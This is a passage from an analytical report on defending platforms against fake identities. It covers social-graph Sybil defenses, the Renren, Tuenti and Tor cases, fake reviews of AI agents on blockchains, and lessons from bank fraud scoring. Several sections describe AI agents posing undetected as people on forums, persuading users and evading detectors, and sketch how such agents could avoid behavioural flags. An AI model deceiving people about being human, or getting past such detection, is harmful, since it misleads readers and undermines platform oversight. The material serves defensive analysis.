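Storage is a partial exception, because a member can keep asking for pieces of the stored data and eventually catch an attacker who has discarded it. But the test works only if the data fill most of each participant's disk, which leaves little room for anything useful.

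Douceur concluded that members can verify identities without an authority only if they all have nearly equal resources, test every identity simultaneously, and require more members to vouch for an identity than there are hostile participants in the whole network. He considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network. Human effort comes closer to meeting the condition of nearly equal resources, since people have about the same number of waking hours, but only while software can't do the task.

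The alternative is an authority, such as the issuer of a personhood credential. Douceur pointed out that some systems already depend on one implicitly. One storage network identified each computer partly by its internet address, so it relied on the organizations that allocate addresses. He warned that a proposed privacy feature for those addresses would undermine this. Platforms that text a code to new users rely on phone companies in the same way. But phone companies never promised to give each person only one number, and SIM farms exploit that.

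### Friendship as a scarce resource

An attacker can buy computers and phone numbers in bulk. In *SybilGuard*, Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) proposed testing for trust between people, which they expected to be much harder to accumulate. They treated the members as a network in which a link joins two accounts whose owners trust each other. An attacker can create any number of fake accounts and link them to one another freely, but has to deceive an honest person to link a fake account to that person's account. This report calls such a link an attack link ("attack edge" in the paper).

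If attack links are few, somebody who wanders at random from friend to friend will rarely reach the fakes. For a walk of *l* steps that starts from a randomly chosen honest account, in a network with *n* accounts and *g* attack links,

P(the walk crosses an attack link) ≤ *g* × *l* ÷ *n*

With a million accounts and 100 attack links, a 20-step walk reaches the fakes at most 0.2% of the time, and a 2,000-step walk at most 20% of the time. The number of fakes doesn't affect these limits.

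SybilGuard turns this into a test for newcomers:

1. Each account decides in advance, for every link by which a walk can arrive, the link by which it will leave. Two walks that arrive by different links always leave by different links.
2. Each account sends out a walk of about 2,000 steps, in a network of a million, and registers a public key with the accounts along the way.
3. An existing member accepts a newcomer only if their two walks meet and the newcomer has registered a key at the meeting point.

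Two honest walks of this length almost always meet, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. A fake's walk has to cross an attack link before it can meet an honest one. Walks that cross the same attack link then follow the same path, because the exits are fixed, and only one key can occupy each position along that path. The operator can therefore register at most about 2,000 fakes per attack link.

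In a later design, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, in *SybilLimit*, replaced the single long walk with many short ones and greatly reduced that number. Their comparison for a network of a million honest members is as follows:

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted per attack link | About 2,000 | About 10 |
| Growth of that number with network size *n* | √*n* × log *n* | log *n* |
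| Attack links beyond which the limit fails | About 15,000 | About 100,000 |
| Attack links needed for fakes to outnumber honest members | 500 | Nearly 100,000 |

There is also a proof that no method based on how quickly walks spread through a network can do much better, because some constant number of fakes per attack link will always get in. These schemes therefore limit how many accounts an operator can run, but they weren't designed to exclude a single fake account with a real friend.

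The guarantees depend on what counts as a link. SybilGuard describes links between colleagues or relatives who trust each other not to launch an attack, and explicitly distinguishes them from friendships in an online chat room.

### A network of eight accounts

*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, by Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, describes SybilRank, which applies the same idea to a site that can see all its users' friendships. The site first gives some trust to accounts it knows are real. At each step, it divides every account's trust equally among that account's friends. It stops after a small number of steps, proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the number of accounts. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result.

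In a small example, Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan are real and all friends with one another, and W, X, Y and Z are fakes, also all linked to one another. In the first version, the only attack link is between Dan and W. The site knows that Ann is real, gives her all the trust, and stops after three steps. In the second version, the operator has also linked X to Cara, Y to Ben and Z to Ann.

| Account | Trust per link, one attack link | Trust per link, four attack links |
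|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Ben and Cara | 7.4% each | 3.9% each |
| Dan | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| W | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| X and Y | 0.7% each | 2.3% each |
| Z | 0.7% | 3.9% |

With one attack link, every real account scores at least four times as high as any fake. The site has to stop the trust circulating early, because otherwise all eight accounts would end up with about 3.8% of it per link. With four attack links, the ranking fails to separate real accounts from fakes even after three steps. Z, the fake that befriended Ann, ties with her three real friends, and the other fakes tie with Ann.

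Only the names in the example mark W, X, Y and Z as fake. If they were four real people who had moved from another country and knew only Dan, the calculation would give them the same scores. Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) showed in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* that this is a general problem. They ran four schemes, including SybilGuard and SybilLimit, on an artificial network with two communities of 256 accounts joined by a few links. The schemes agreed closely only in ranking the 256 accounts in the trusted account's own community above everyone else. Within each community, their rankings had little in common.

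The schemes therefore in effect find the community around a trusted account. They work if all the honest members form a single close-knit community, but many social networks consist of several loosely connected ones. An operator of fake accounts can exploit this with a few links to well-chosen accounts. To counter this, SybilRank starts from trusted accounts in many communities at once, which helps if the site knows of a real account in each.

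### Who chooses the trusted accounts

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed for file-sharing networks in 2003, shows how much depends on those starting points. Each member rates the others by how many good and bad files they supplied, and the system scales each member's positive ratings so that they add up to 1. It then counts a rating for more if the person who gave it has high ratings too. It repeats the following calculation until the results stop changing:

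new trust = (1 − *a*) × (ratings received, weighted by the raters' trust) + *a* × starting trust

Only a few pre-trusted members, such as the network's founders, have any starting trust.

Suppose that honest members give 1% of their trust to a group of fakes, which give all of theirs to one another. If *a* is zero, trust enters the group and never leaves, so the fakes eventually hold all of it. If *a* is 10%, some trust returns to the founders in every round, and the fakes' share settles at about 8%. Adding more fakes to the group doesn't raise it. But if the operator controls a founder with a tenth of the starting trust, the share roughly doubles to 17%. EigenTrust needs only a much smaller authority than a credential issuer, but somebody still has to choose the founders, and the operator has a strong reason to become a founder.

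### What happened on real networks

The designers of SybilGuard and similar schemes expected fake accounts to cluster together because they would have few links to real users. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) tested this on Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users. The study covered about 660,000 fake accounts that Renren had banned, including 100,000 found by the researchers' own detector.

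About 80% of the fakes had no fake friends. Most of the others belonged to one large group of 63,541 accounts, which had 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million links to real users, an average of 155 real friends each. At SybilLimit's rate of ten fakes per attack link, those 9.8 million links would admit 98 million fakes. The links within the group were apparently accidental. The operators' software sought out popular users to befriend, including successful fakes, and fakes accepted nearly every request they received.

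The operators had managed this without being able to hold a conversation. They used attractive photographs, and 77% of a sample of 1,000 fakes claimed to be women, compared with 47% of all users. Real users accepted only 26% of the fakes' friend requests, but the fakes sent so many that this was enough.

Fake accounts on the social network Renren made friends differently from real users. Ordinary users had 79% of their friend requests accepted, and their friends often knew one another, while a fake's friends almost never did. A rule that flagged anyone who sent 40 requests an hour would have caught about 70% of the fakes and no real users in the sample. By combining request rates, acceptance rates and links between friends, Yang and colleagues identified 99% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 0.5% of real users. Both figures come from a sample in which half the accounts were fake, and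 Renren had already caught all of those fakes.

SybilRank nevertheless worked well at Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. Fourteen Tuenti employees checked accounts that users had reported, and only about 5% of those accounts were fake. Of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious, about 90% were fake, and of the 50,000 most suspicious, close to 100% were. Cao and colleagues designed SybilRank to catch cheap fakes made in bulk, which can't befriend many real people, and Tuenti evidently had many of these. The results don't show how many better-connected fakes were ranked as less suspicious and escaped inspection.

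*Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) reports a later test at Tuenti that compared the 20,000 accounts ranked lowest by each system. Only 43% of SybilRank's were fake, compared with 95% of Íntegro's. Íntegro predicts which real users are likely to accept a fake's request, using traits such as their number of friends and how recently they updated their profiles, and gives less weight to all of those users' links. An operator can easily change how a fake account behaves but has no control over the real users it befriends. If likely victims' links count for a tenth of a normal link, 1,000 attack links to those users do only as much damage as 100 at normal weight.

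Facebook researchers also used real people's reactions as evidence. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, which examines whom a new account tries to befriend and how those people respond. It distinguished new fake accounts from new real ones with an AUC above 0.9, even when the accounts had sent only a few friend requests.

### An attack on Tor

In 2014, Tor was the target of a Sybil attack in which the fake identities were relays, the computers that volunteers run to pass Tor's traffic along. Someone who runs many relays can try to work out who is visiting which site. According to a security advisory that Tor's developers published that July, an attacker added about 115 relays in January and kept them running for five months. Together they made up 6.4% of the capacity through which users enter the network.

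The developers' monitoring software had reported the new relays as soon as they appeared, but the developers decided that the relays were too small a part of the network to worry about. That was reasonable for any single connection, but Tor users periodically change their entry relay. Someone who chose an entry relay three times had an 18% chance of using one of the attacker's at least once, and someone who chose ten times had a 48% chance.

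Tor already limited the attacker's influence without identifying anyone. Its software mostly chooses relays in proportion to their capacity, so an attacker gains little by dividing the same capacity among 115 relays instead of 10. Such a rule prevents an operator from gaining power by multiplying identities, but it doesn't stop one with substantial resources from buying a share large enough to do harm.

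### AI agents that review one another

The most recent large measurement of fake identities comes from a system built for AI agents. ERC-8004 is a standard for public blockchain registries where agents can register and their customers can leave ratings, which are meant to help an agent decide whether to deal with a stranger. All the agents are declared as AI agents, so nobody has to tell them from people, but anyone reading the ratings still needs to know how many independent reviewers left them.

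In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The registry's only rule against self-promotion is that an agent's owner or authorised operator can't rate it, but an owner can get around this by opening a new wallet. The researchers therefore traced who first funded each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers who shared a first funder.

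| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Some of the flagged reviewers may be unrelated despite sharing a funder, because a company that gives many customers their first coins could produce the same pattern. But the reviewers' behaviour often supports the researchers' interpretation. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a perfect score of 100. All but one of the wallets then did nothing else.

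Reviewers can attach a payment reference to show that they were customers. On Base, 770 ratings had one, and 92.6% of those came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. The payment reference therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and readers can't use it to judge whether a reviewer is independent.

Xiong and colleagues attribute this to nobody checking the references. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also found that 669 of the references pointed to real transactions. An operator who pays their own agent gets most of the money back, so checking that a payment took place would add only the fees to the cost of a fake review. A platform that treats purchases or subscriptions as evidence that a user is human has the same problem if the operator can be both buyer and seller.

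The registry's built-in summary takes a simple average and allows almost any number as a rating, so one reviewer can also outweigh all the others. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. The researchers recommend a fixed scale, a median or trimmed average, and a limit on how much each reviewer or funder can contribute. A median would stop a lone attacker, because controlling it takes about half the ratings. If the flagged reviewers on Base really were coordinated, a median wouldn't have helped there, because they wrote 93% of the ratings.

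A limit per funder is more promising, since it would treat the 80 wallets as one reviewer. An operator would respond by funding each wallet from a different source, which is more work but may not cost much more.

### Paying operators to confess

Blockchain companies face a similar problem when they give free tokens to past users in an "airdrop". Each wallet that meets the conditions gets a share, so operators prepare thousands of wallets in advance. Before its 2024 airdrop, LayerZero, whose software passes messages between blockchains, offered to let operators keep 15% of their tokens if they reported their own wallets. Operators it caught later would get none. The company then published a list of about 800,000 suspected wallets.

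An operator who cares only about the tokens should confess if the chance of being caught is above 85%. The offer can therefore persuade operators who think they are easy to detect, but those with the most carefully separated wallets have a reason to stay silent. As a result, a count of confessions can't show how many wallets the filter missed.

The method works because the company holds something the operators want. A discussion site usually doesn't, unless it has taken a deposit from new members.

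### When agents can make friends

A forum that adopted one of the friendship schemes would rely on attack links being hard to get, but these links were already cheap before language models. Boshmaf and colleagues cite a price of $26 or less for connecting a fake account to 1,000 users. If those users were real and each link admitted ten fakes, an operator would pay about a quarter of a cent per accepted account.

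Agents can also hold the conversations that Renren's fakes couldn't. The accounts in the Zurich experiment persuaded strangers to reply, vote for them and change their minds. They weren't trying to make friends, so the experiment doesn't show how many lasting ties an agent can form. But an agent that joins a group, talks to several members and waits for them to send friend requests would not show the signs that exposed fakes on Renren, because it would send few requests, most would be accepted, and its friends would know one another.

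Íntegro's approach should last longer, because it analyzes the people whom fakes befriend. But it works only if some people are much more likely than others to accept a fake. If agents become such good company that almost anyone might befriend one, almost everyone will be a likely victim, and Íntegro will reduce the weight of almost every link equally.

People who hand over their accounts cause a different problem. Yu and colleagues count an honest account that an attacker takes over as a fake, so all of its friendships become attack links. If someone with 150 friends lets an operator's agent run the account, the operator gains 150 attack links, enough for about 1,500 more fakes under SybilLimit. Renting a few well-connected accounts could be more useful to the operator than building many new ones.

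Links that people form in person remain hard for an agent to get. A site could count only those links, as SybilGuard proposes, and this would work reasonably well for a university or a town. But most members of a large public forum have never met another member, so the forum would have almost no links to count.

### Limits that don't identify anyone

A platform can also limit what fakes achieve together without trying to find them. Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues call this Sybil tolerance, as opposed to Sybil detection, in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*. SumUp, one such scheme, collects votes through the network of friendships and limits how many can pass along each link. In a simplified version where each link can carry one vote, an operator whose 1,000 fakes have 20 links to real users can get at most 20 votes counted, even if the platform doesn't know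 which votes are fake.

SybilGuard provides a similar limit by sorting the accounts that a member accepts into groups, so that the fakes behind *g* attack links fall into at most *g* groups. A site that wanted a jury to settle a dispute could pick one account from each of 2*g* + 1 groups and be sure of an honest majority. It would need seven groups if there were three attack links and 10,001 if there were 5,000, so the method works only where attack links are few.

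Because these limits apply per link, opening more accounts doesn't help the operator. With a posting limit per account, an operator with 1,000 accounts gets 1,000 times the allowance. But a limit per link deters operators only if links are expensive. If an operator can buy links at 2.6 cents each, 1,000 counted votes cost $26, compared with the $20 that the seller mentioned earlier would charge for 1,000 Reddit upvotes.

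A platform can base its limits on something harder to get than an online friendship, such as a payment source, a phone number of a type that SIM farms rarely have, or a tie to someone the platform's staff have met. None of these shows that a person is typing, and none has to reveal a member's name to other members. The platform limits the votes, invitations and reach of everything connected to the same source, whether a person or an agent is using it.

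Like credentials, these limits do much less to protect conversation, since an agent with one account, one real friend and a normal posting rate stays within all of them. They also give very little influence to a person who joins knowing nobody. This is another burden on newcomers, and it lasts until existing members befriend them, which may take longer once members suspect that strangers are agents.

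## What bank fraud scoring shows about an adapting opponent

Banks and card companies have spent decades scoring payments for fraud while thieves keep changing their methods. They also record their losses, so their data show in detail how graded scoring performs over time against opponents who adapt.

### From a score to a decision

When a customer types card details into a shop's website, the bank receives the amount, the shop, the time and often details of the device and delivery address. It checks these against where the customer usually shops, how much they usually spend and how many payments they have made in the past hour. A model trained on earlier payments known to be honest or fraudulent then estimates the probability that this one is fraudulent, so a low score is good, unlike a low human-likelihood score.

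Within moments, the bank approves the payment, declines it or requires an extra identity check. For online payments, this check often uses 3D Secure, a protocol in which the customer provides a one-time password, a PIN or a biometric, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

If the only choices are to approve or decline, the bank can use the same rule as a platform deciding whether to refuse an account. In terms of *p*, the probability of fraud, the bank should decline when

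*p* > cost of a wrong decline ÷ (loss from a fraud + cost of a wrong decline)

In Britain the average loss from "remote purchase" fraud, in which a thief uses stolen card details online, by phone or by post, was £132 in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. Suppose that a wrong decline costs the bank £5 in lost fees and customers who switch to another card. The threshold for declining a payment is then 5 ÷ (5 + 132), or 3.6%. About 96% of the payments just above the threshold are honest, but declining them still saves the bank money because one fraud costs about as much as 26 wrong declines. The threshold falls as payments get larger, from 20% for a £20 payment to 0.25% for a £2,000 one.

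Few payments have a probability of fraud near 3.6%. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018) estimated in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* that about 4.4 in every 10,000 American payments by card, cheque and bank transfer, including cash withdrawals, were fraudulent in 2015. From that starting rate, the evidence has to raise the odds of fraud about 86-fold for the probability to reach 3.6%.

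A step-up check gives the bank a third choice. If one honest customer in ten gives up when asked for a code, and this costs the bank an average of 50p per check, the best policy depends on how often thieves pass the check.

| Cheapest action for a £132 payment | If thieves pass 25% of checks | If thieves pass 75% of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Below 0.5% | Below 1.5% |
| Ask for a code | 0.5% to 12% | 1.5% to 4.3% |
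| Decline | Above 12% | Above 4.3% |

When thieves learn to pass the check, the middle band shrinks, and the bank has to decline many customers it could previously have asked for a code.

The calculation also assumes that the bank bears the loss, but often somebody else does. American merchants generally pay for remote card fraud, but the card's issuer pays if 3D Secure authenticated the payment. A bank that bore all of a £1,000 loss would decline payments with a fraud probability above 0.5%, while one that bore only 15% of it would decline only those above 3.2%. Most of the harm from an undeclared agent in a discussion falls on the readers, so a platform that considers only its own losses will also set its threshold too leniently.

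### When the opponent learns the rule

A model trained on last year's fraud works only if this year's fraud looks similar, and thieves have a strong incentive to make it look different. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats this as a game in which the opponent knows the classifier's rule and alters the inputs whenever it gains more by getting through than it loses by making the change.

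The type of classifier they used adds or subtracts points for each feature and flags anything whose total is too high. Suppose a bank declines payments that score above 4 points, and a thief's payment scores 6.

| Feature of the payment | Points towards fraud | Cost to the thief of removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign internet connection | 2.5 | £1 to rent a local connection |
| Unfamiliar device | 2 | £8 to copy the victim's browser profile |
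| Purchase of £400 | 1.5 | £300, by spending only £100 |

The thief has to lower the score by 2 points and spends £1 to do it. Once the bank retrains on such thefts, it gives more weight to the unfamiliar device, and the thief pays £8 to disguise that too. The size of the purchase stays useful to the bank for longer, because a thief who makes a smaller purchase to look harmless also steals less.

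Something like this seems to have happened in Britain, where remote purchase fraud cases rose from 1.4 million in 2016 to 3.2 million in 2025, while the average loss fell from £300 to £132. UK Finance credits authentication and one-time codes with reducing the average loss. Across Europe, card fraud often consists of repeated small payments that avoid detection or exploit exemptions from authentication, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025).

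An agent in a discussion doesn't face the same sacrifice, because writing like a reasonable person both disguises it and helps it persuade. A better disguise may even make it more effective. Limiting how often it posts is the closest parallel to limiting the size of a purchase, since an agent that posts less also achieves less.

Dalvi and colleagues tested their idea on 2,412 genuine emails and 481 spam messages. They let the spammer make up to 20 changes to each message. They also built a classifier that accounted for such changes by estimating how likely each innocent-looking message was to be spam that a spammer had disguised with little effort.

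| Spammer's tactic | Spam that the ordinary classifier missed | Spam that the adversary-aware classifier missed |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | Not tested |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Twenty well-chosen words got every spam message past the ordinary classifier. The improved classifier did as well as if the spammer had changed nothing, and it flagged no genuine email in that test. However, the researchers had programmed it with what the spammer could do and how much effort each change would take. Operators of AI agents don't publish that information, and they can invent disguises that a defender has not considered.

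The contest also did not settle when both sides kept adapting. The spammer added the words that looked most innocent, so the classifier learned to treat them as suspicious. When the spammer dropped those words, they came to look innocent again, and the classifier's results swung between two levels. Retraining on recent data can restore old weaknesses, so a platform has reason to keep its old examples.

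In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that real opponents don't start with perfect knowledge of the classifier, but they showed that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about a simple spam filter to get past it. A thief who tries a stolen card on small purchases learns from each approval, and an operator who opens 20 accounts learns from which ones survive.

### Where card fraud went after the chip

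Thieves can also move to a channel with weaker checks. A bank card's magnetic stripe holds fixed data that anyone with the right device can copy, while a chip is much harder to counterfeit. Britain introduced chip cards with PINs for shop purchases in 2005. Card fraud fell by 13% that year to £439 million, but fraud by internet, phone and mail order grew by 21%, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud says APACS*.

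Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge (2020) compare the effect of chip cards to "bulldozing a floodplain", because fraud moved into new channels. Counterfeiting also recovered, because shoppers now typed their PINs everywhere, so PINs were easier to steal, and thieves could still use a copied magnetic stripe abroad. Counterfeit losses on British cards grew by 46% in 2007 and 18% in 2008, according to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*. These losses have since fallen to £4.7 million a year, as other countries adopted chips.

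The United States switched to chip cards later. Between 2015 and 2016, chip payments rose from 3% to 26% of in-person card spending. Gerdes and colleagues report that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion over the same period, but remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so the combined total increased.

Displaced thieves don't account for all of the increase in remote fraud, because people were also shopping online more. British losses from remote card fraud rose by 243% between 2001 and 2008, while online shopping rose by 524%, so remote fraud fell by about 45% relative to online spending. On American debit cards that use networks such as Visa and Mastercard, remote fraud rose by 2.6 cents per $100 (from 14.3 to 16.9 cents) in the two years before chips and by less than 2 cents in the two years after, according to the Kansas City Fed.

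It attributes this partly to American thieves not needing to move, since they could still use counterfeit cards with magnetic stripes, and a stolen card often needed no PIN. Later Kansas City Fed research found that in-person fraud on those networks still took 14.2 cents per $100 in 2023, compared with 0.7 cents on cards in the European Economic Area (EEA). A strong check achieves little if the old route stays open. A platform would leave a similar gap if it demanded a face scan at sign-up but reset lost accounts by email.

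Defenders can also catch up in the new channel. Australia and France later reduced their rates of remote card fraud with stronger authentication, substitute card numbers, machine-learning risk models and real-time monitoring.

### When the real customer makes the payment

Since 2020, European law has required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, which means the customer must provide two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone that the bank recognises. The *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require such proof. Authentication probably explains only part of this difference, since thieves may have other reasons to prefer shops outside the area.

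For bank transfers the benefit is less clear, and authenticated transfers sometimes have higher fraud rates than others. The report suggests that this is because banks authenticate riskier payments more consistently (Payment Expert, *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn*, 2025). Platforms will probably see the same pattern with step-up checks. In the tiered policy at the start of this report, the check stopped 80% of the agents it tested. But about 18% of the accounts that passed were agents, compared with 0.3% of those that never had to take it, so a reader who saw only these two figures might conclude that the check let agents in.

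Total payment fraud in the EEA rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, but stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments. In Ireland, it rose by more than a quarter in 2025, to €180 million, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026).

Much of the remaining fraud involves tricking customers into making the payment themselves, so all the evidence the bank collects about the device, the location and the person is genuine. This kind of fraud accounted for more than half of European transfer fraud by value in 2024, Cyprus Mail reports. British banks call it authorised push payment fraud. Their customers lost £576.4 million to it in 2025, 19% more than in 2024, while losses from unauthorised payments fell by 5% to £703.4 million. Authorised fraud also makes up more than two thirds of reported fraud cases in open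 banking, where customers pay through other companies' apps, according to Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026).

Even within authorised fraud, criminals have moved away from what banks can check. In one type of scam, a criminal impersonates a solicitor or a bank and supplies new account details. Banks can fight this by telling customers whether the name on the account matches the one they typed. Such scams now cause just under a quarter of authorised losses, down from more than half in 2020. In the other type, the customer pays the person they meant to pay, for an investment that doesn't exist or to help a lover they have met only online, so the names match. The first payments are also often small. Losses from this type rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million, though many of these scams began earlier, because victims can take years to realise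 what has happened.

A customer's explanation of what a payment is for may be the best evidence banks have left. In April 2025, an employee at a British branch called the police about two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering and had come back to pay £15,000 more. The roofers were waiting outside in their van. Such calls prevented £58.8 million in losses in 2025, according to UK Finance, but this required 12,034 emergency calls.

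### Invented, copied and stolen identities

Criminals also falsify the evidence of who a customer is. A synthetic identity mixes real details, such as somebody's national insurance number, with an invented name and date of birth. The criminal opens an account, borrows and repays small sums until the record looks good, then borrows as much as possible and disappears. Since the borrower never existed, nobody complains of impersonation, and the bank may record the loss as an ordinary bad debt. This is the closest equivalent in banking to a false persona with a carefully built history.

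Fraudsters can also copy a real customer. *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2020) described an invitation-only Russian market that offered profiles of more than 260,000 internet users. The profiles combined passwords and browser cookies with device and behavioural fingerprints, so a buyer could resemble the victim on all these signals at once. Sellers were offering this correlated evidence, which defeats naive scoring, years before language models could hold a conversation.

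Deepfakes threaten accounts that people open remotely. The applicant typically photographs an identity document and records a selfie, and the bank's software checks that the face is live and matches the document. An attacker can hold a screen showing a false face up to the camera, or feed a false video straight into the app in place of the camera's signal. A better liveness check can't prevent the second attack on its own, so the bank also has to establish that the video came from a real camera, for instance through device attestation.

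The foreword to UK Finance's report warns of deepfakes and such "selfie injections" during account openings. Two companies that sell fraud detection, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, wrote it, and they attach no figures to the claim. UK Finance's own counts don't show a surge:

| Type of fraud in the UK, 2025 | Cases | Change in cases from 2024 | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a card account in someone else's name | 21,141 | −13% | £16.1 million |
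| Taking over someone's existing card account | 82,030 | −10% | £37.8 million |
| Telephone banking fraud | 2,904 | −22% | £7.9 million |

Losses from telephone banking fraud were the lowest on record. UK Finance attributes this to software that recognises customers' voices and to falling use of telephone banking. If cloned voices were routinely defeating that software, these losses would probably have risen.

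However, the figures are only weak evidence about deepfakes in general. They cover confirmed cases with a loss, so they would miss a synthetic customer whose default looked like bad debt, or an account that a criminal opened with a deepfake just for receiving stolen money. They suggest that taking over a real customer's account is a more common form of card fraud than opening a false one.

### What banks know that forums don't

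Payment fraud is a useful guide to how opponents adapt, but a much less reliable guide to how well a forum could respond.

| | Payment with a stolen card | Persuasive false persona on a forum |
|---|---|---|
| How the defender discovers a miss | The cardholder disputes the payment | Often nobody notices |
| What the defender knows about the account | The customer's legal identity | Perhaps an email address or phone number |
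| How far the defender can undo the harm | The bank can refund the customer and sometimes recover the money | The forum can delete posts, but people have already read them |
| What an error costs | A sum of money | No agreed amount |

Disputes matter most because they supply the labelled examples a bank uses to retrain its model. British customers reported about 438,300 authorised scams between October 2024 and March 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). These labels contain errors because some people dispute payments they made, and because establishing whether a payment was fraudulent is often too expensive, as Gerdes and colleagues note. A bank also never learns what would have happened to a payment it declined. But customers who want their money back still regularly correct the bank's mistakes.

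A forum user persuaded by an agent has no equivalent of a bank statement that would reveal the deception. In the Zurich experiment on Reddit, agents won deltas, which users award to comments that change their views, and nobody who awarded one had an obvious reason to report the agent. The forum therefore has few examples for retraining its detector beyond the agents it has already caught.

Late corrections are also less useful. The spammer on X who changed methods 40 times in six months kept each one for four or five days on average. If X had waited two weeks for complaints before retraining, it would have been about three methods behind. X could respond within hours because it could see the spam directly, but a platform could not detect a good false persona that way.

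Banks do worst against the scams that most resemble a false persona. In a romance scam, a stranger builds trust through conversation, and the victim makes an average of 9.7 payments. Losses from these scams reached £39.2 million in 2025, the highest on record. Banks have far more evidence about both parties than a forum does, and a direct financial reason to act, but they still often fail to stop the payments when the customer believes in the relationship.

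Refunds also undo less of the harm than they seem to. British victims have recovered 88% of the roughly £360 million they lost to scams covered by the mandatory refund scheme, but much of that money came from banks rather than the criminals. In the EEA, customers bore about 85% of losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority. In both cases the harm can be measured in money, so a regulator can shift the loss to the company best placed to prevent it. Nobody has a comparable figure for the harm when a reader changes their mind about a vaccine or a candidate after talking to an agent.

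Platforms could use some of what banks know about fraud. About 66% of authorised fraud cases in Britain start online, though these account for only 32% of the losses. When UK Finance shared intelligence with a large platform, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts. The result is encouraging, although UK Finance wants technology companies to help pay for fraud and so has an interest in showing that they could do more. A bank that identifies a romance scam could tell the dating site which profile was responsible. This would work only against personas that eventually ask for money, and a political operator's agents never need to do that.

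### Containment and its costs

British banks have contained fraud without ending it. Card fraud fell from 8.4p per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025. Total losses from payment fraud were only 6% higher in 2025 than in 2020, well below inflation, but the number of cases rose by 33% to 4.1 million. Banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. This requires permanent monitoring, constant retraining and an industry-funded specialist police unit, most of which a volunteer-run forum could not afford. Honest customers also have to put up with codes, delays and wrongly declined payments.

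The fraud that remains increasingly relies on real people. Criminals talk customers into revealing one-time codes, then use the codes to add the victims' cards to their own digital wallets. They also move stolen money through "mules", who let others use their bank accounts. British banks disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025. A mule's identity documents, face and account history can all be genuine, like those of someone who rents out a verified forum account.

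If forums make false accounts expensive, operators will probably do the same and pay real members to post for them. An operator with a few convincing agents can also persuade members, as a scammer persuades a bank's customer, and those members may then repeat the argument sincerely, in their own words and from their own accounts. They would pass every check, and a forum that restricted them would be doing so because of what they believe.

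## Who is wrongly shut out

A platform can also restrict real people without meaning to. In the opening example, the detector caught 95% of the 50,000 agents and wrongly flagged 2% of the 950,000 people. If agents get better at imitating people, the detector might catch only 60% of agents while still flagging 2% of people, and so miss 20,000 agents instead of 2,500. The platform can catch 95% again by also flagging accounts with higher scores, but many of those accounts belong to people.

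To estimate how many, assume again that people's scores and agents' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and measure all distances in standard deviations:

1. About 2% of a bell curve lies more than 2.054 below its average, so the platform's threshold is 2.054 below the average person's score.
2. At first, 95% of agents scored below the threshold, which put it 1.645 above the average agent's score. The two averages were therefore 2.054 + 1.645 = 3.699 apart.
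3. Once only 60% of agents score below it, the threshold is just 0.253 above their average, and the gap between the averages has shrunk to 2.307.
4. To catch 95% again, the platform has to move the threshold to 1.645 above the agents' new average. That is 2.307 − 1.645 = 0.662 below the average person's score.
5. About 25% of a bell curve lies more than 0.662 below its average, so the detector now flags 25% of people, or about 241,000.

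If *d* is the gap between the averages and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*, the calculation is

false-positive rate at 95% detection = Φ(1.645 − *d*)

About 84% of the flagged accounts would now belong to people, up from 29%. The platform could choose to catch fewer agents, since catching each of the last few means wrongly flagging far more people than catching each of the others.

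| Agents caught | People wrongly flagged | Extra people flagged per extra agent caught, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 19,000 | |
| 80% | 68,000 | 5 |
| 90% | 145,000 | 15 |
| 95% | 241,000 | 39 |

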